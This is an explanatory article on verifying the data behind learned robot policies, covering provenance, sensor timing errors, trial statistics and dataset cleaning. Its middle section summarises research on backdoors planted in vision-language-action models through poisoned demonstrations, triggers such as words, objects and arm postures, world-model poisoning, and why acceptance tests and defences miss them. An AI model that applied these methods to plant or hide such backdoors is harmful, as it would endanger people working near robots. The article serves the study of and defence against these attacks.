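# Verifying the data behind learned robot control in factories, homes, hospitals and streets

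## How learned robots use data, and what it would mean to verify it

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has specified in advance. A learned policy is instead a model, trained on data, that turns what a robot senses, and often a written instruction, into movement commands. Much of the data consists of recordings of people guiding robots through tasks. This method has brought robots closer to doing jobs such as folding laundry, for which engineers have never managed to write adequate rules, but it also makes a robot's behaviour depend on the quality of the recordings. Some writers conclude that such a robot cannot be reliable until somebody has verified both the data it learned from and the data it acts on. One problem with this "verify-first" claim is that "data" and "verified" can each mean several different things.

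### From a recording to a running robot

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to pick a red block off a table and put it in a tray. A common way to start is teleoperation, in which a person uses controls linked to the robot to move it through the job while a computer logs the robot's state and cameras film the scene (Potter 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). One recorded attempt is called an episode, and an episode guided by a person is called a demonstration. The sensors (cameras, and the encoders that measure the angle of each joint) produce readings, and the recording software timestamps them and files them together. Errors can enter at either step, for example through a miscalibrated camera or a wrong timestamp. Potter adds that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful, so somebody also has to choose which episodes to keep, which roboticists call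 curation.

Each recording then needs labels giving the instruction ("put the red block in the tray"), whether the attempt succeeded, and perhaps the second at which the grasp began. Models can now do this work. Nvidia's Flora writes timed captions for filtering training data, scores partial progress for reinforcement learning and judges whether a finished attempt succeeded. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model labels 200,000 hours of recordings a day. Keeping up with that would take 25,000 people, each watching at normal speed for eight hours a day, so people can check only a sample of the labels at this scale.

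A few hundred episodes of one block on one table make a narrow training set, so the company will probably add recordings from other laboratories and robots. These sources may follow different conventions. One group may log joint angles in degrees and another in radians, or one may store the position the gripper was told to reach and another the position it reached. Whoever merges the files has to notice these differences.

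Developers are under pressure to merge datasets because robot data is scarce. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time held roughly one year of data. Robot datasets have since grown quickly. The investment firm Activant Capital puts the training data for Generalist AI's GEN-0, released in November 2025, at more than 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cites a Dyna Robotics report whose title claims a million hours, or about 114 years, which is still only about a thousandth of Goldberg's figure. The founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, still complained of a data shortage in November 2026, according to *Investors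 have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Developers therefore also train on episodes that no robot ever performed. Goldberg writes that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but badly for robots that handle things, because contact depends on tiny deformations and microscopic friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post on robot learning, adds AI-generated video as a source. Such video doesn't record a real event, so if it shows a block falling, a checker can only assess whether a real block would have fallen that way.

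Training turns this mixture into a policy. In behavioural cloning, the basic method, the model predicts the next action from the camera images and joint positions at one moment of an episode. The training program compares the prediction with what the operator did, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this over the whole dataset. It treats the recorded action as correct even if the operator fumbled or the files pair the action with the wrong image. Many current systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions. Typically a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network produces a short sequence of movements.

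Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who swaps or alters that file changes the robot's behaviour without touching the training episodes. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release.

Once a robot is at work, new images and joint readings keep changing its next command, even if its weights stay fixed. Gao and colleagues point out that the sensors run at different rates, with different noise and delay, and that the scene keeps moving during the computation, so a target can be out of date before the arm reaches it. They give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp may have been a poor choice, or the arm may have moved too late. These failures look the same to a bystander, so attributing one to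 bad data requires records from each component.

### What a check can establish

People use "verified" for at least four properties of data. Data has integrity if it has stayed complete, unchanged and in the same order since a stated moment. It is authentic if it comes from the device or person named as its source. It is accurate if it correctly describes what happened. Its provenance is the record of where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

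Software is good at checking integrity and authenticity. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a code made with a private key, and it ties that fingerprint to whoever holds the key. Accuracy is harder for software to check, as a small fault in the block-and-tray recordings will show.

Suppose a robot's camera signs every file it produces, but its clock is 0.2 seconds fast. An image taken at noon is stamped 0.2 seconds past noon, and the recording software pairs it with the joint positions and commands from that later moment. If the gripper is moving at ten centimetres a second, each image shows it two centimetres behind its position in the joint log. The command to close is therefore paired with an image of the gripper still two centimetres short of the block, and a policy trained on these episodes will tend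 to close too early. Checking the signature and hash would not reveal the error, because the file did come from that camera and nobody has altered it.

An engineer could expose the fault by comparing the motion in the video with the motion in the joint log and finding the constant lag. A provenance record would not reveal the lag, but once the engineer had found it, a good record would show which other episodes came from the same camera. That may save weeks of work.

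### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

Markus Levin stated the verify-first claim most plainly around the turn of 2026, in crypto.news' opinion piece *Robotics will break AI unless we fix data verification first*. He concludes that "trustless" data, which a robot can check cryptographically instead of taking on faith, "makes reliable autonomy possible". Levin co-founded XYO, a company that verifies and authenticates real-world data, according to Blockworks' profile, *Markus Levin*. He therefore has an interest in the remedy, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but doesn't refute his claim.

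Levin's evidence is thin. He begins with language models, citing a Stanford study in which 24 of them had trouble separating what is true from what a user believes, and official reports by the consulting firm Deloitte with citations to works that apparently do not exist. He argues that such errors are only embarrassing in a report but could injure someone when a robot acts on them. That concern is fair, but tampered data did not cause the false citations. Levin himself attributes hallucination to the way developers train and evaluate models, so signed training data would not have prevented them.

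Levin argues that robots fail because their data does not reflect the places where they work. He says failures rarely stem from a lack of data, but gives no count of failures to support this. Even if he is right, that mismatch is a problem of accuracy and coverage, while his main remedy, cryptographic proof, addresses integrity and authenticity. He also says verification would resist sensor drift, but a drifting sensor can still produce inaccurate readings with valid signatures.

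Levin, in *Robotics*, a guest post for the cryptocurrency site CryptoSlate, also proposes that robots and nearby devices share their sensor readings on a blockchain (a ledger kept jointly by many computers) and score one another's readings for consistency. This comparison can help check accuracy, and it should work best where many devices observe the same thing, as in a warehouse aisle. When a camera on a gripper is inside a kitchen cupboard, no other device is there to check its readings. Comparison also fails when ten devices share the same flaw, because their wrong readings will match.

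Levin also cites a $20 million investment in OpenMind, a robotics software company, as a sign of growing consensus, though an investment shows only that someone expects customers. In an opinion piece in Fortune (2025), OpenMind's chief executive asked for verification and reputation systems like those for people, with public rules and explainable decisions, which would go beyond checking data. Tal (2026) argues in *We can't control AI if we can't control where it gets its information from* that safety for AI in general has to start with the origin of information.

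The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer had made a more careful general case in August 2025, in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* on Schneier on Security. They argue that AI systems are only as good as the integrity of their training data and decision-making, and that devices that act on the physical world can cause physical harm when their input is corrupted. They want integrity to be the organising principle of AI security. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including computing overhead that can slow real-time systems, which include robots.

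Schneier and Ottenheimer use "integrity" more broadly than the definition above, to mean that information is accurate as well as unaltered. The failures their essay lists include the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost because one program calculated in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds, and the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data led an automated system to push the nose down repeatedly. Nobody forged anything in either case, and a signature on the faulty sensor's output would have been valid. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend both signing sensor data and using diverse input channels that can check one another, but only the second could have helped with a fault like the 737 MAX's. With a definition this broad, nearly any failure involving information counts as an integrity failure, which makes the claim that AI needs integrity easy to accept but hard to test.

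### Data or engineering

Levin took his opening from a debate that closed the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta in May 2025. Science Robotics published the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that physics supplies clean models for controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail outside them. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness, and reported that with more demonstrations, robots began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to do so.

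Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Lausanne and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", and Billard stressed that real robot data is scarce and simulation is limited. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine data and models. Tedrake came to roughly the same view. He expects robotics to need both, but considers it unsettled which should lead.

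They were arguing about how much data robots need and how much engineering. Levin complains that both camps take the trustworthiness of the data for granted. He seems to be right about forgery, since nobody in MIT CSAIL's account mentions tampering. But the complaint is unfair about accuracy, because Goldberg, who moderated, devotes a good part of his editorial to data that looks right and is physically wrong. The older engineering methods that he wants to combine with learning are also designed for measurements that may be wrong. A Kalman filter blends each new reading with a prediction and gives less weight to whichever has the larger expected error. RANSAC, another of his examples, discards readings that do not fit the pattern formed by the rest. Both methods work without signatures and address the kind of error that a signature would not detect.

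Goldberg proposes combining learning with such methods to get robots into paid work, and letting them gather data as they do it. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help out.

### Two readings of the claim

The verify-first claim can be read strongly, to mean that no learned robot becomes reliable without verified data, or weakly, to mean that unverified data is one important source of failure among several. Levin's headline and closing line commit him to the strong reading, but his examples, where they concern data at all, would support only the weak one.

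The strong reading would be false if a learned robot did a stated job reliably although nobody had verified the data behind it. Ambi's sorters might be an example, but Goldberg does not describe how the company checks its data, so it is unclear whether they qualify. A fair test has to state in advance which files carry signatures, who reviews which labels, and what share of episodes somebody compares with a second sensor. If "verified" instead means accurate, complete and representative of everything the robot will ever meet, then each failure proves after the fact that the data was not verified, and no robot could count against the claim.

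The weak reading depends on how many of a robot's failures come from defects in its data, which experiments can help measure. A laboratory can train the same policy twice, once on clean episodes and once on episodes with a known defect, such as shifted timestamps or a few planted recordings, and compare the failure rates on a real robot. Outside the laboratory, investigators can count how many incidents trace back to data. The weak reading clearly holds if repairing the data removes half of a robot's failures, but if it removes only one in a hundred, engineers have more urgent problems to fix.

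Verified data can be insufficient under either reading. For example, a flawless set of block-and-tray episodes contains nothing about a child's hand on the table. Reliability is also different from safety. A safety function, such as a separately engineered protective stop, limits harm whatever the learned policy commands, so an unreliable robot with a good safety function may only waste time.

### How many clean trials

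Testers need to express reliability as a number, which they usually have to estimate from a limited run of trials. Even a run with no failures, the best possible result, supports a weaker claim than one might expect.

Let p be the chance that the robot fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Setting the threshold of surprise at 5% gives

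(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and, after taking natural logarithms of both sides,

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The exact limit is always slightly lower, so the approximation is cautious. The limit is 15% after 20 trials without a failure, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1%, only about one in twenty series of 300 trials would have no failures. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

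Goldberg says Ambi has 22 years of robot data from its 100 million packages, or roughly 520 packages an hour. At that rate, a few drops an hour would be a failure rate between about 0.5% and 1%. This rough calculation from round figures suggests that a robot can be commercially useful at about the failure rate that 300 clean trials can support, provided that a failure means a dropped parcel and a person is on call. Where a failure could injure someone, the tolerable rate may be thousands of times lower, and the number of clean trials needed rises in proportion.

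The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Three hundred picks of a red block under office lights are no evidence about a blue block in low evening sun. Nor are they evidence about a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour, planted through poisoned data or tampered training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Unless the testers happen to include the trigger, a robot with a backdoor can pass any number of trials. Trials can also fail to be independent without the testers noticing. If all 300 share one camera calibration, one tray position and one afternoon, they are closer to a single trial repeated than to 300 samples of the robot's ordinary work. The count also applies to only one set of weights. When a company keeps retraining its robots on the data they collect at work, as Goldberg recommends, each new set of weights starts again at n = 0, unless the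 company can show some other reason to think the new policy fails no more often than the old.

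## Poisoned demonstrations in shared robot datasets

Ordinary trials are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so it matters how easily somebody could plant one. Many people train robot policies on episodes that strangers recorded. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, lets anyone with a cheap robot arm record and share demonstrations. Its community collection has held 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes, and nobody can vouch for every contributor. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, found that three poisoned episodes were enough to plant a backdoor in a real robot's policy.

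### Three episodes added to 320

Bühler and Schutera used smolVLA, a small VLA meant for affordable hardware, and an SO-101, a low-cost arm that hobbyists can 3D-print. An operator recorded 400 episodes of the arm picking up a blue Lego brick and placing it on a black square. Bühler and Schutera set 80 aside and trained a shared starting model on the other 320. They then trained three final models from that starting model: one on the clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added, and one with three added. Each poisoned episode paired an instruction containing a trigger word with commands that moved the arm to a fixed posture and kept it there. The attack was meant to cause denial of service by making the robot stop doing its job whenever the trigger word appeared in an instruction.

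They then ran 120 trials of each model on the real arm. They tested three wordings of the instruction, each without the trigger word and with it at the start, middle or end, and ran ten trials of each combination. That gave 30 trials without the word and 90 with it. A trial succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

When the training data included three poisoned episodes, the robot failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the trigger word. Its arm locked into the posture from those episodes. The word was just as effective in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although it had appeared only at the start during training. Without the word, all three models succeeded about half the time.

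The first result is more certain than the second. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 90 trials puts the true success rate below about 3.3% at 95% confidence. The figure for normal instructions comes from only 30 trials per model, and 15 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 69%. The poisoning could therefore have lowered the robot's ordinary performance by several percentage points without anyone noticing.

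The robot trained on unpoisoned data also failed about half the time. Bühler and Schutera attribute this to the time limit, the brick's random position, limited computing resources, and noise from moving cameras and motors. Even a perfect defence against poisoning would not have prevented these failures.

### What a single poisoned episode did

Bühler and Schutera report that one poisoned episode cut success under the trigger word to 6.7%, which they compare with the 50% success rate without the word. This comparison overstates the effect of the poisoning, because the unfamiliar word alone lowered success. The unpoisoned model, which had not been trained on the word, succeeded only 27.8% of the time when the instruction contained it.

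The fair comparison is therefore between success rates of 27.8% and 6.7%, or about 25 and 6 successes in 90 trials each. The strangeness of the word caused roughly half of the apparent damage, so the poisoned episode can account only for the rest.

The fall from 25 successes to 6 is too large to attribute to chance in the trials. Chance in training could still have contributed, because Bühler and Schutera trained only one model on each dataset and so could not measure how much the response to a strange word varies between training runs. The model trained with one poisoned episode also didn't adopt the attacker's posture. Its predicted joint angles were about as close to those in the 80 held-out episodes with the trigger word as without it, and the arm moved in roughly the right direction but missed. The model may have partly learned the backdoor, or the extra episode may have made it more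 sensitive to odd wording. The result for three episodes is much less ambiguous, because an arm is unlikely to settle into the attacker's chosen posture by chance.

Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one kind of model, one robot and one trigger word, all in a laboratory. Three of the 323 episodes were poisoned, or about 1%. They extend this result to the LeRobot community collection, where 1% would be about 230 of 22,900 episodes, but they say nobody knows whether the attack would work at that scale.

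The projection assumes that an attack's success depends on the share of episodes that are poisoned. Bühler and Schutera also cite work on language models by Souly and colleagues, in which about the same number of poisoned samples, 250, was enough for models between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If robot policies behave in the same way, adding clean episodes will not weaken the attack, and an attacker might need far fewer than 230 poisoned episodes. However, a community collection mixes many tasks and robots, and an association planted on one arm may not carry over to another. An experiment could settle whether the share or the number matters by keeping the number of poisoned episodes fixed while adding clean ones.

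### What an attacker has to control

Other researchers have studied targeted attacks, in which the trigger makes the robot carry out a different task that the attacker chose. This is harder than making the robot stop, because the robot has to approach, grasp, carry and release an object correctly, and a mistake at any stage ruins the attack.

An attacker who controls only some of the training episodes can sometimes plant a backdoor in a robot's model. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset online and knows nothing about the model that others will train on it. In their attack, GoBA, the trigger is an object in the robot's view, and the robot is meant to pick up that object instead of the one in its instruction. They poisoned 10% of the training episodes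 and tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0 and OpenVLA, in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. With the trigger present, π0 completed the attacker's task 97% of the time and OpenVLA 58% of the time. Neither became noticeably worse at its normal tasks.

Ten per cent is a high poisoning rate, and the attack weakens sharply at lower rates. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of GoBA in LIBERO with 1% of episodes poisoned, and π0 completed the attacker's task 13% of the time. Their different trigger object and movements may explain part of the gap from the original GoBA result. The triggered robot still failed at its instructed task in 73% of trials, against 9% for an unpoisoned π0 that saw the same trigger. At low doses, an attacker who controls only data seems able to make a robot fail at its task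 much more easily than make it perform the attacker's. The smolVLA result fits this pattern.

Huang and colleagues' own attack overcomes this limit. With 1% of episodes poisoned, the simulated robots completed the attacker's task 78% of the time on average across four VLAs. In one of these tests, replacing 5 of 500 episodes gave a success rate of 86%. The method assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and controls its training, so that the clean episodes don't drown out the few poisoned ones. The results therefore don't show that someone could hijack a robot just by uploading five episodes. BadVLA, by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues (2025), also requires control of training. It changes the part of the model that processes images, so that a picture containing the trigger produces very different internal signals from the same picture without it.

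Huang and colleagues also tried their attack on a real arm, with 2 poisoned episodes for every 200 clean ones. When the trigger, a blue cup, was on the table, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its instructed task in 72. Like the 6.7%, the 72 failures need to be compared with a baseline. An unpoisoned model failed in 30 of 80 trials even without the cup, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often it failed with the cup present. The 46 completions are better evidence that the attack worked, because a robot told to put a toy apple in a bowl would hardly ever carry a blue cup to a plate by accident.

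Some attackers would need access to the robot as well as its data. In *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a slightly unusual starting posture of the arm. The attacker supplies poisoned episodes without knowing the model, and somebody later has to set the arm to that posture. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who would have a legitimate reason to touch it. They poisoned 10% of the data in small datasets for five tasks and trained five kinds of policy for a real SO-101 arm. The robot failed about 90% to 98% of the time when it started from the trigger posture, while its success rate without the trigger fell by less than four percentage points.

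Guo and colleagues also lack a control, because they give no failure rate for unpoisoned policies that start from the same posture. But they searched for postures close to the normal one, so the posture alone is less likely to have caused most of the failures. Their results in simulation are weaker. On the longest LIBERO tasks, two of the five policies failed no more often with the trigger than without it.

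Simulation can also overstate how well an attack works. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks under the same conditions, with 4% of episodes poisoned. One of them, TabVLA (apparently an early version of the attack now called DropVLA), makes the gripper open when the trigger appears. With a visual trigger, it worked 94% of the time on a simulated robot but only 20% of the time on a real Franka arm that used the same kind of model. The paper's own targeted attack, BackdoorVLA, uses an object together with a phrase in the instruction as its trigger, and it worked about as well on the real arm (50%) as in simulation (48%). Nobody can yet predict from a simulation which attacks will still work with real lighting and cameras.

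### Poison in generated data

Developers short of robot data have begun to use world models, which generate video of what a robot would see next. Some world models can produce a whole demonstration from a starting image and a written instruction, and another model then estimates the robot's actions from the video. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest data supplier could exploit this. The supplier sells recordings of safe, competent work but makes faint changes to some images. The recordings look normal to a person, and a policy trained on them directly would be safe. But when the developer gives the altered images to a world model, it generates a dangerous demonstration instead of the one requested. The supplier doesn't have to tamper with the world model but needs a copy of it to work out the changes. Rathbun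 and colleagues consider this realistic because few developers can afford to train their own world models.

Researchers tested the attack on Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 with nine objects that a robot could mishandle, such as a fork on a plate going into the microwave. They generated 20 videos for each object and setting and judged them by eye. With a vague instruction and an unfamiliar camera angle, between 5% and 100% of the videos showed the dangerous action, depending on the object. With a specific instruction and a familiar angle, none of the videos showed it for six of the nine objects. A developer can write specific instructions, but the supplier chooses the scene and the camera angle.

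Rathbun and colleagues did not train a VLA on these videos, because the world model still showed objects appearing from nowhere or held by the gripper in impossible ways. They completed the full attack only in a toy simulation where an agent had to get past a single wall. The agent learned by trial and error inside a different world model, where they altered 5% of the starting images. The agent solved the task normally until the trigger appeared, then tended to move in the attacker's chosen direction. Nobody in these studies used this method to compromise a real robot.

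The table compares the attacks by the control they require. Apart from BadVLA and the world-model attack, the shares refer to training episodes.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Poisoned share | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word (Bühler and Schutera) | Episodes, and a word in the instruction | 0.3% and 0.9% | Real arm |
| GoBA (Zhou and colleagues) | Episodes, and an object in view | 10% | Simulation only |
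| TabVLA or DropVLA, as run by Li and colleagues | Episodes, and a visual or written trigger | 4% | Simulation and real arm |
| BackdoorVLA (Li and colleagues) | Episodes, an object in view and a phrase | 4% | Simulation and real arm |
| State Backdoor (Guo and colleagues) | Episodes, and the arm's starting posture | 10% | Simulation and real arm |
| BadVLA | The model and its training, and a visual trigger | Varies by test | Simulation; later a real arm, by Guo and colleagues |
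| Sparse poisoning (Huang and colleagues) | Episodes, the model and its training, and an object in view | 1% | Simulation and real arm |
| World-model attack (Rathbun and colleagues) | Source images, a copy of the world model and, for a backdoor, an object in view | 5% of starting images | Simulation only |

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Before putting a robot to work, a buyer will normally run it on its intended tasks and count the failures. A backdoor survives this test because the model learns to imitate the clean episodes as well as the poisoned ones. If the same scene and instruction led to two different actions, the model would learn a compromise between them and perform worse on its normal tasks. The trigger prevents this by distinguishing the poisoned episodes from the clean ones.

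In tests, poisoned models have performed about as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so a buyer could not pick out a backdoored robot by its success rate. In Huang and colleagues' test with five replaced episodes, the poisoned model succeeded at 95.2% of its normal tasks, compared with a published 97.6% for a clean model. In GoBA's tests, most of the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean ones.

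A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it occurs naturally in one trial in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 trials is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. Even then, the tester would see one failure and would have to recognise it as more than an ordinary mistake. Hardly anyone would investigate one more failure by a robot that fails half its normal attempts, like the one with the Lego brick.

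Testers could try odd words, extra objects and unusual postures. These tests are useful even when there is no backdoor, since they would have exposed the unpoisoned smolVLA's trouble with an unfamiliar word. But they are very unlikely to find a backdoor unless the testers have some idea of what to look for, because the attacker can choose almost any word or object as the trigger. Checking predictions against recordings takes fewer resources than running a robot, but it may not reveal a backdoor either. The smolVLA model trained with one poisoned episode predicted joint angles about as well as the clean one, even when the trigger word was present.

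### Defences against backdoors

Researchers have mostly tried to weaken backdoors after training, by cleaning up either the robot's inputs or the model. These attempts have gone badly.

Li and colleagues tested several input filters on OpenVLA in simulation. With no defence, BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task 75% of the time. Adding random noise to the images or making small random changes to the instruction made no difference. When a language model screened instructions for triggers, the attack still worked 55% of the time. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction reduced the success rate to zero for both the attack and normal tasks.

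Guo and colleagues tested three defences adapted from other fields against State Backdoor. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after they removed up to 10% of the model's neurons. Compressing the images to half quality left the attack's success rate at 86% and badly hurt normal performance. Semantic Shield, which steers a model's visual attention towards relevant parts of the image, lowered the average success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. The trigger was in the joint positions, so it's not surprising that the two image defences did so little.

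Huang and colleagues gave their poisoned model 5,000 more training steps on clean data, which might overwrite what it had learned from the poisoned episodes, but the attack's success rate fell only from 86% to 73%. Compressing or blurring the images had a similar effect. Normal performance also dropped in each case, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the robot had become worse at everything.

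All of these tests appear in papers that propose attacks, so the researchers had little reason to spend months tuning a defence. Better defences may exist or may follow, but no method in these studies reliably removes a backdoor from a trained policy and leaves a useful robot.

None of them measured how well a developer could find the poisoned episodes before training, which Bühler and Schutera leave to future work. Some of the poisoned episodes look easy to catch. Each one in the smolVLA experiment repeats one still image and one command for its full length, so a short program that checks for motionless episodes would probably flag it. GoBA's poisoned episodes are real demonstrations in which the arm does something other than the instructed task, so a model that labels videos might detect the mismatch. Rathbun and colleagues call poisoned demonstrations of this kind trivial to detect by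 inspection, though they did not test this.

Such checks have to cover every episode. A person who watches 30 of the 323 episodes in the smolVLA dataset has about a three-in-four chance of seeing none of the bad ones. An attacker who knows about a check can also evade it, for example by recording poisoned episodes with natural movement. Inspection would fail against the faintly altered images meant for a world model, because the original recordings show safe work. The developer would have to inspect the generated videos too, and Rathbun and colleagues found that existing automatic filters for such videos were unreliable or useless without adaptation.

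### What provenance would change

Bühler and Schutera conclude that open-source robotics should treat dataset provenance as a first-class concern. Their experiment gives a good reason to care where episodes come from, but it does not test any provenance system, and how much one would help depends on who the attacker is.

Provenance helps most against unknown outsiders. If a project accepts episodes only from people it can identify, it blocks the easiest attack, which is to open an account and upload a poisoned dataset. The project will also lose some honest contributors, and open collections exist largely because they are easy to join.

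When somebody discovers a bad episode, records also show what else the same contributor supplied and which policies were trained on it, so a developer may be able to search a few hundred episodes instead of 22,900. Deleting the bad episodes doesn't repair those policies. Huang and colleagues' backdoor mostly survived further training on clean data, so the safe course is to retrain from a model that predates the poisoning. That requires records that link each set of weights to its training episodes and starting model. Bühler and Schutera's models started from a published smolVLA base model, and anyone who builds on such a base inherits the effects of training data they never downloaded. For generated episodes, the records need to identify the source images as well as the world model, or nobody can trace a dangerous video back to the supplier who caused it.

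Guo and colleagues propose that the owner of a dataset could plant a trigger posture in it, then later test whether someone else's robot responds to that posture. A robot that does must have learned from the dataset. In their tests, the correct posture ranked first among the candidates 97% of the time. This evidence stays in the model's weights even if the paperwork is lost. But the planted trigger is itself a backdoor, and anyone who learns the posture can activate it.

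Provenance does much less against a contributor the developer trusts. Rathbun and colleagues' attacker is a commercial data supplier, and Guo and colleagues' is a technician doing routine maintenance. Either could have a real name, a contract and a good history. If such a supplier signs a poisoned episode, the signature is valid. The record may deter some people and will help investigators afterwards, but it won't stop the robot from learning the backdoor. Where the attacker controls training, as in BadVLA, even an accurate record of every clean episode would not show the tampering.

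Nobody knows how common these attacks are, so it is hard to say how much protection is worth paying for. These studies report no such attack on a robot outside research, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. A robot with a backdoor behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, and an arm that then freezes looks much like one with an ordinary fault.

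## Accidental errors in robot datasets and the tools that look for them

A dataset can contain bad episodes even if no one has attacked it. Cameras drop frames, clocks fall out of sync, operators get tired, and people attach the wrong instruction to a recording. Teams that cleaned public robot datasets for training have published their findings, and some discarded a large share of the recordings. How much these errors worsen the robots' behavior is less clear.

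### What teams found in public data

*ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zerith Robotics prepared 10,000 hours of real-robot recordings to train a policy. The company recorded 6,000 hours itself and took the other 4,000 from four public datasets. In one of them, RoboMIND 2.0, the team found corrupted files, all-zero poses, control delays, and identical values stored as both state and action. AgiBot World Beta had gaps in the actions, inconsistent gripper units and a delay of about one second. In RoboChallenge, camera images were out of sync with actions, and some episodes contained long stretches without movement.

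Some of these faults would teach a robot a specific wrong behaviour. The state records where the arm is, and the action usually records where it should go next. If the two are identical throughout a file, a policy trained on it will tend to keep the arm still. Inconsistent gripper units can cause similar trouble. If a gripper opens to 8 centimetres, one laboratory might log the fully open position as 0.08 metres, and another might log it as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Software that reads 0.08 on the second scale will treat an open gripper as almost closed.

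Han and colleagues give the most detailed figures for the fourth dataset, ABC-130K, whose creators reported 3,553 hours. Filtering alone left 2,363 hours, about two thirds, and repairs recovered another 501, for a total of 2,864. The most common fault was a gap in the non-image data, such as joint readings. The team considered these gaps repairable in about 73% of records and too long in another 5%. Timestamp problems were repairable in 31% of records and too severe in 3%, and 2.6% of records failed the check for missing camera frames. One record can have several faults, so these percentages overlap.

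The team filled gaps of up to 14 frames by interpolation, which estimates missing values from the readings on either side. This is probably harmless while an arm moves smoothly through empty space, but it could hide a brief slip or collision. Interpolation also changes the file, so a hash made at the time of recording would no longer match. A developer who accepted only untouched recordings would lose the 501 repaired hours.

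AMAP CV Lab cleaned a larger collection for its own robot model. *ABot-M0* (2026) reports that the lab started with more than 7 million episodes from six public datasets and discarded about 16%, leaving more than 6 million that total over 9,500 hours. Some instructions were empty or contained only meaningless characters. Others were matched to the wrong video frames, and the lab repaired these by recalculating the alignment between files. The lab discarded recordings that did not specify which numbers meant movement, rotation or gripper control, since a wrong guess would have given the robot wrong commands.

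These discard rates are not error rates. AMAP CV Lab also removed recordings in which the wrist camera could not see the work area. Such recordings may be accurate but of little use for training. Neither team reports how many episodes had each of the more alarming faults, such as the one-second delay.

The results also do not show how much the cleaning helped. Han and colleagues report that training on their 10,000 hours of recordings before the final training stage raised success from 57.2% to 93.7% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the LIBERO simulated tasks with changes such as new lighting and camera angles. They did not train a comparison policy on the uncleaned recordings, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how individual repairs affected success.

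### A valid file with a one-second error

The delay in AgiBot World Beta shows how large an error can be in an otherwise normal-looking file. Han and colleagues do not say which recordings it separated, so suppose that it lay between the camera and the joint log. If the gripper moves at 0.3 metres a second, the error is

0.3 m/s × 1 s = 0.3 m

Each image is therefore paired with a gripper position 30 centimetres from the one it shows, a distance greater than the width of most objects on a kitchen table. The error grows with the arm's speed and is zero when the arm is still. A signature on the file would still verify, as with the fast camera clock in the block-and-tray example.

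File and timestamp checks look for missing fields, unreadable files, dropped frames and times that run backwards. They take little enough computation to run on every episode, but they don't show whether different clocks agree. *PIER* (2026) audited 34,350 rows from 72 episodes in a public dataset. Every required field was present, and no episode failed the timeline check. Yet the clock attached to the original actions and the clock of the file containing them typically differed by 73 milliseconds, and by as much as 154. *PIER* warns against treating these differences as errors between live sensors. But combining the data using the wrong clock could create such an error, of up to 4.6 centimetres at the same gripper speed.

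Merged datasets with different conventions can also pass a format check, because two recordings may use lists of the same length whose numbers mean different things. Gao and colleagues point out that good documentation makes such mismatches detectable but does not prevent them.

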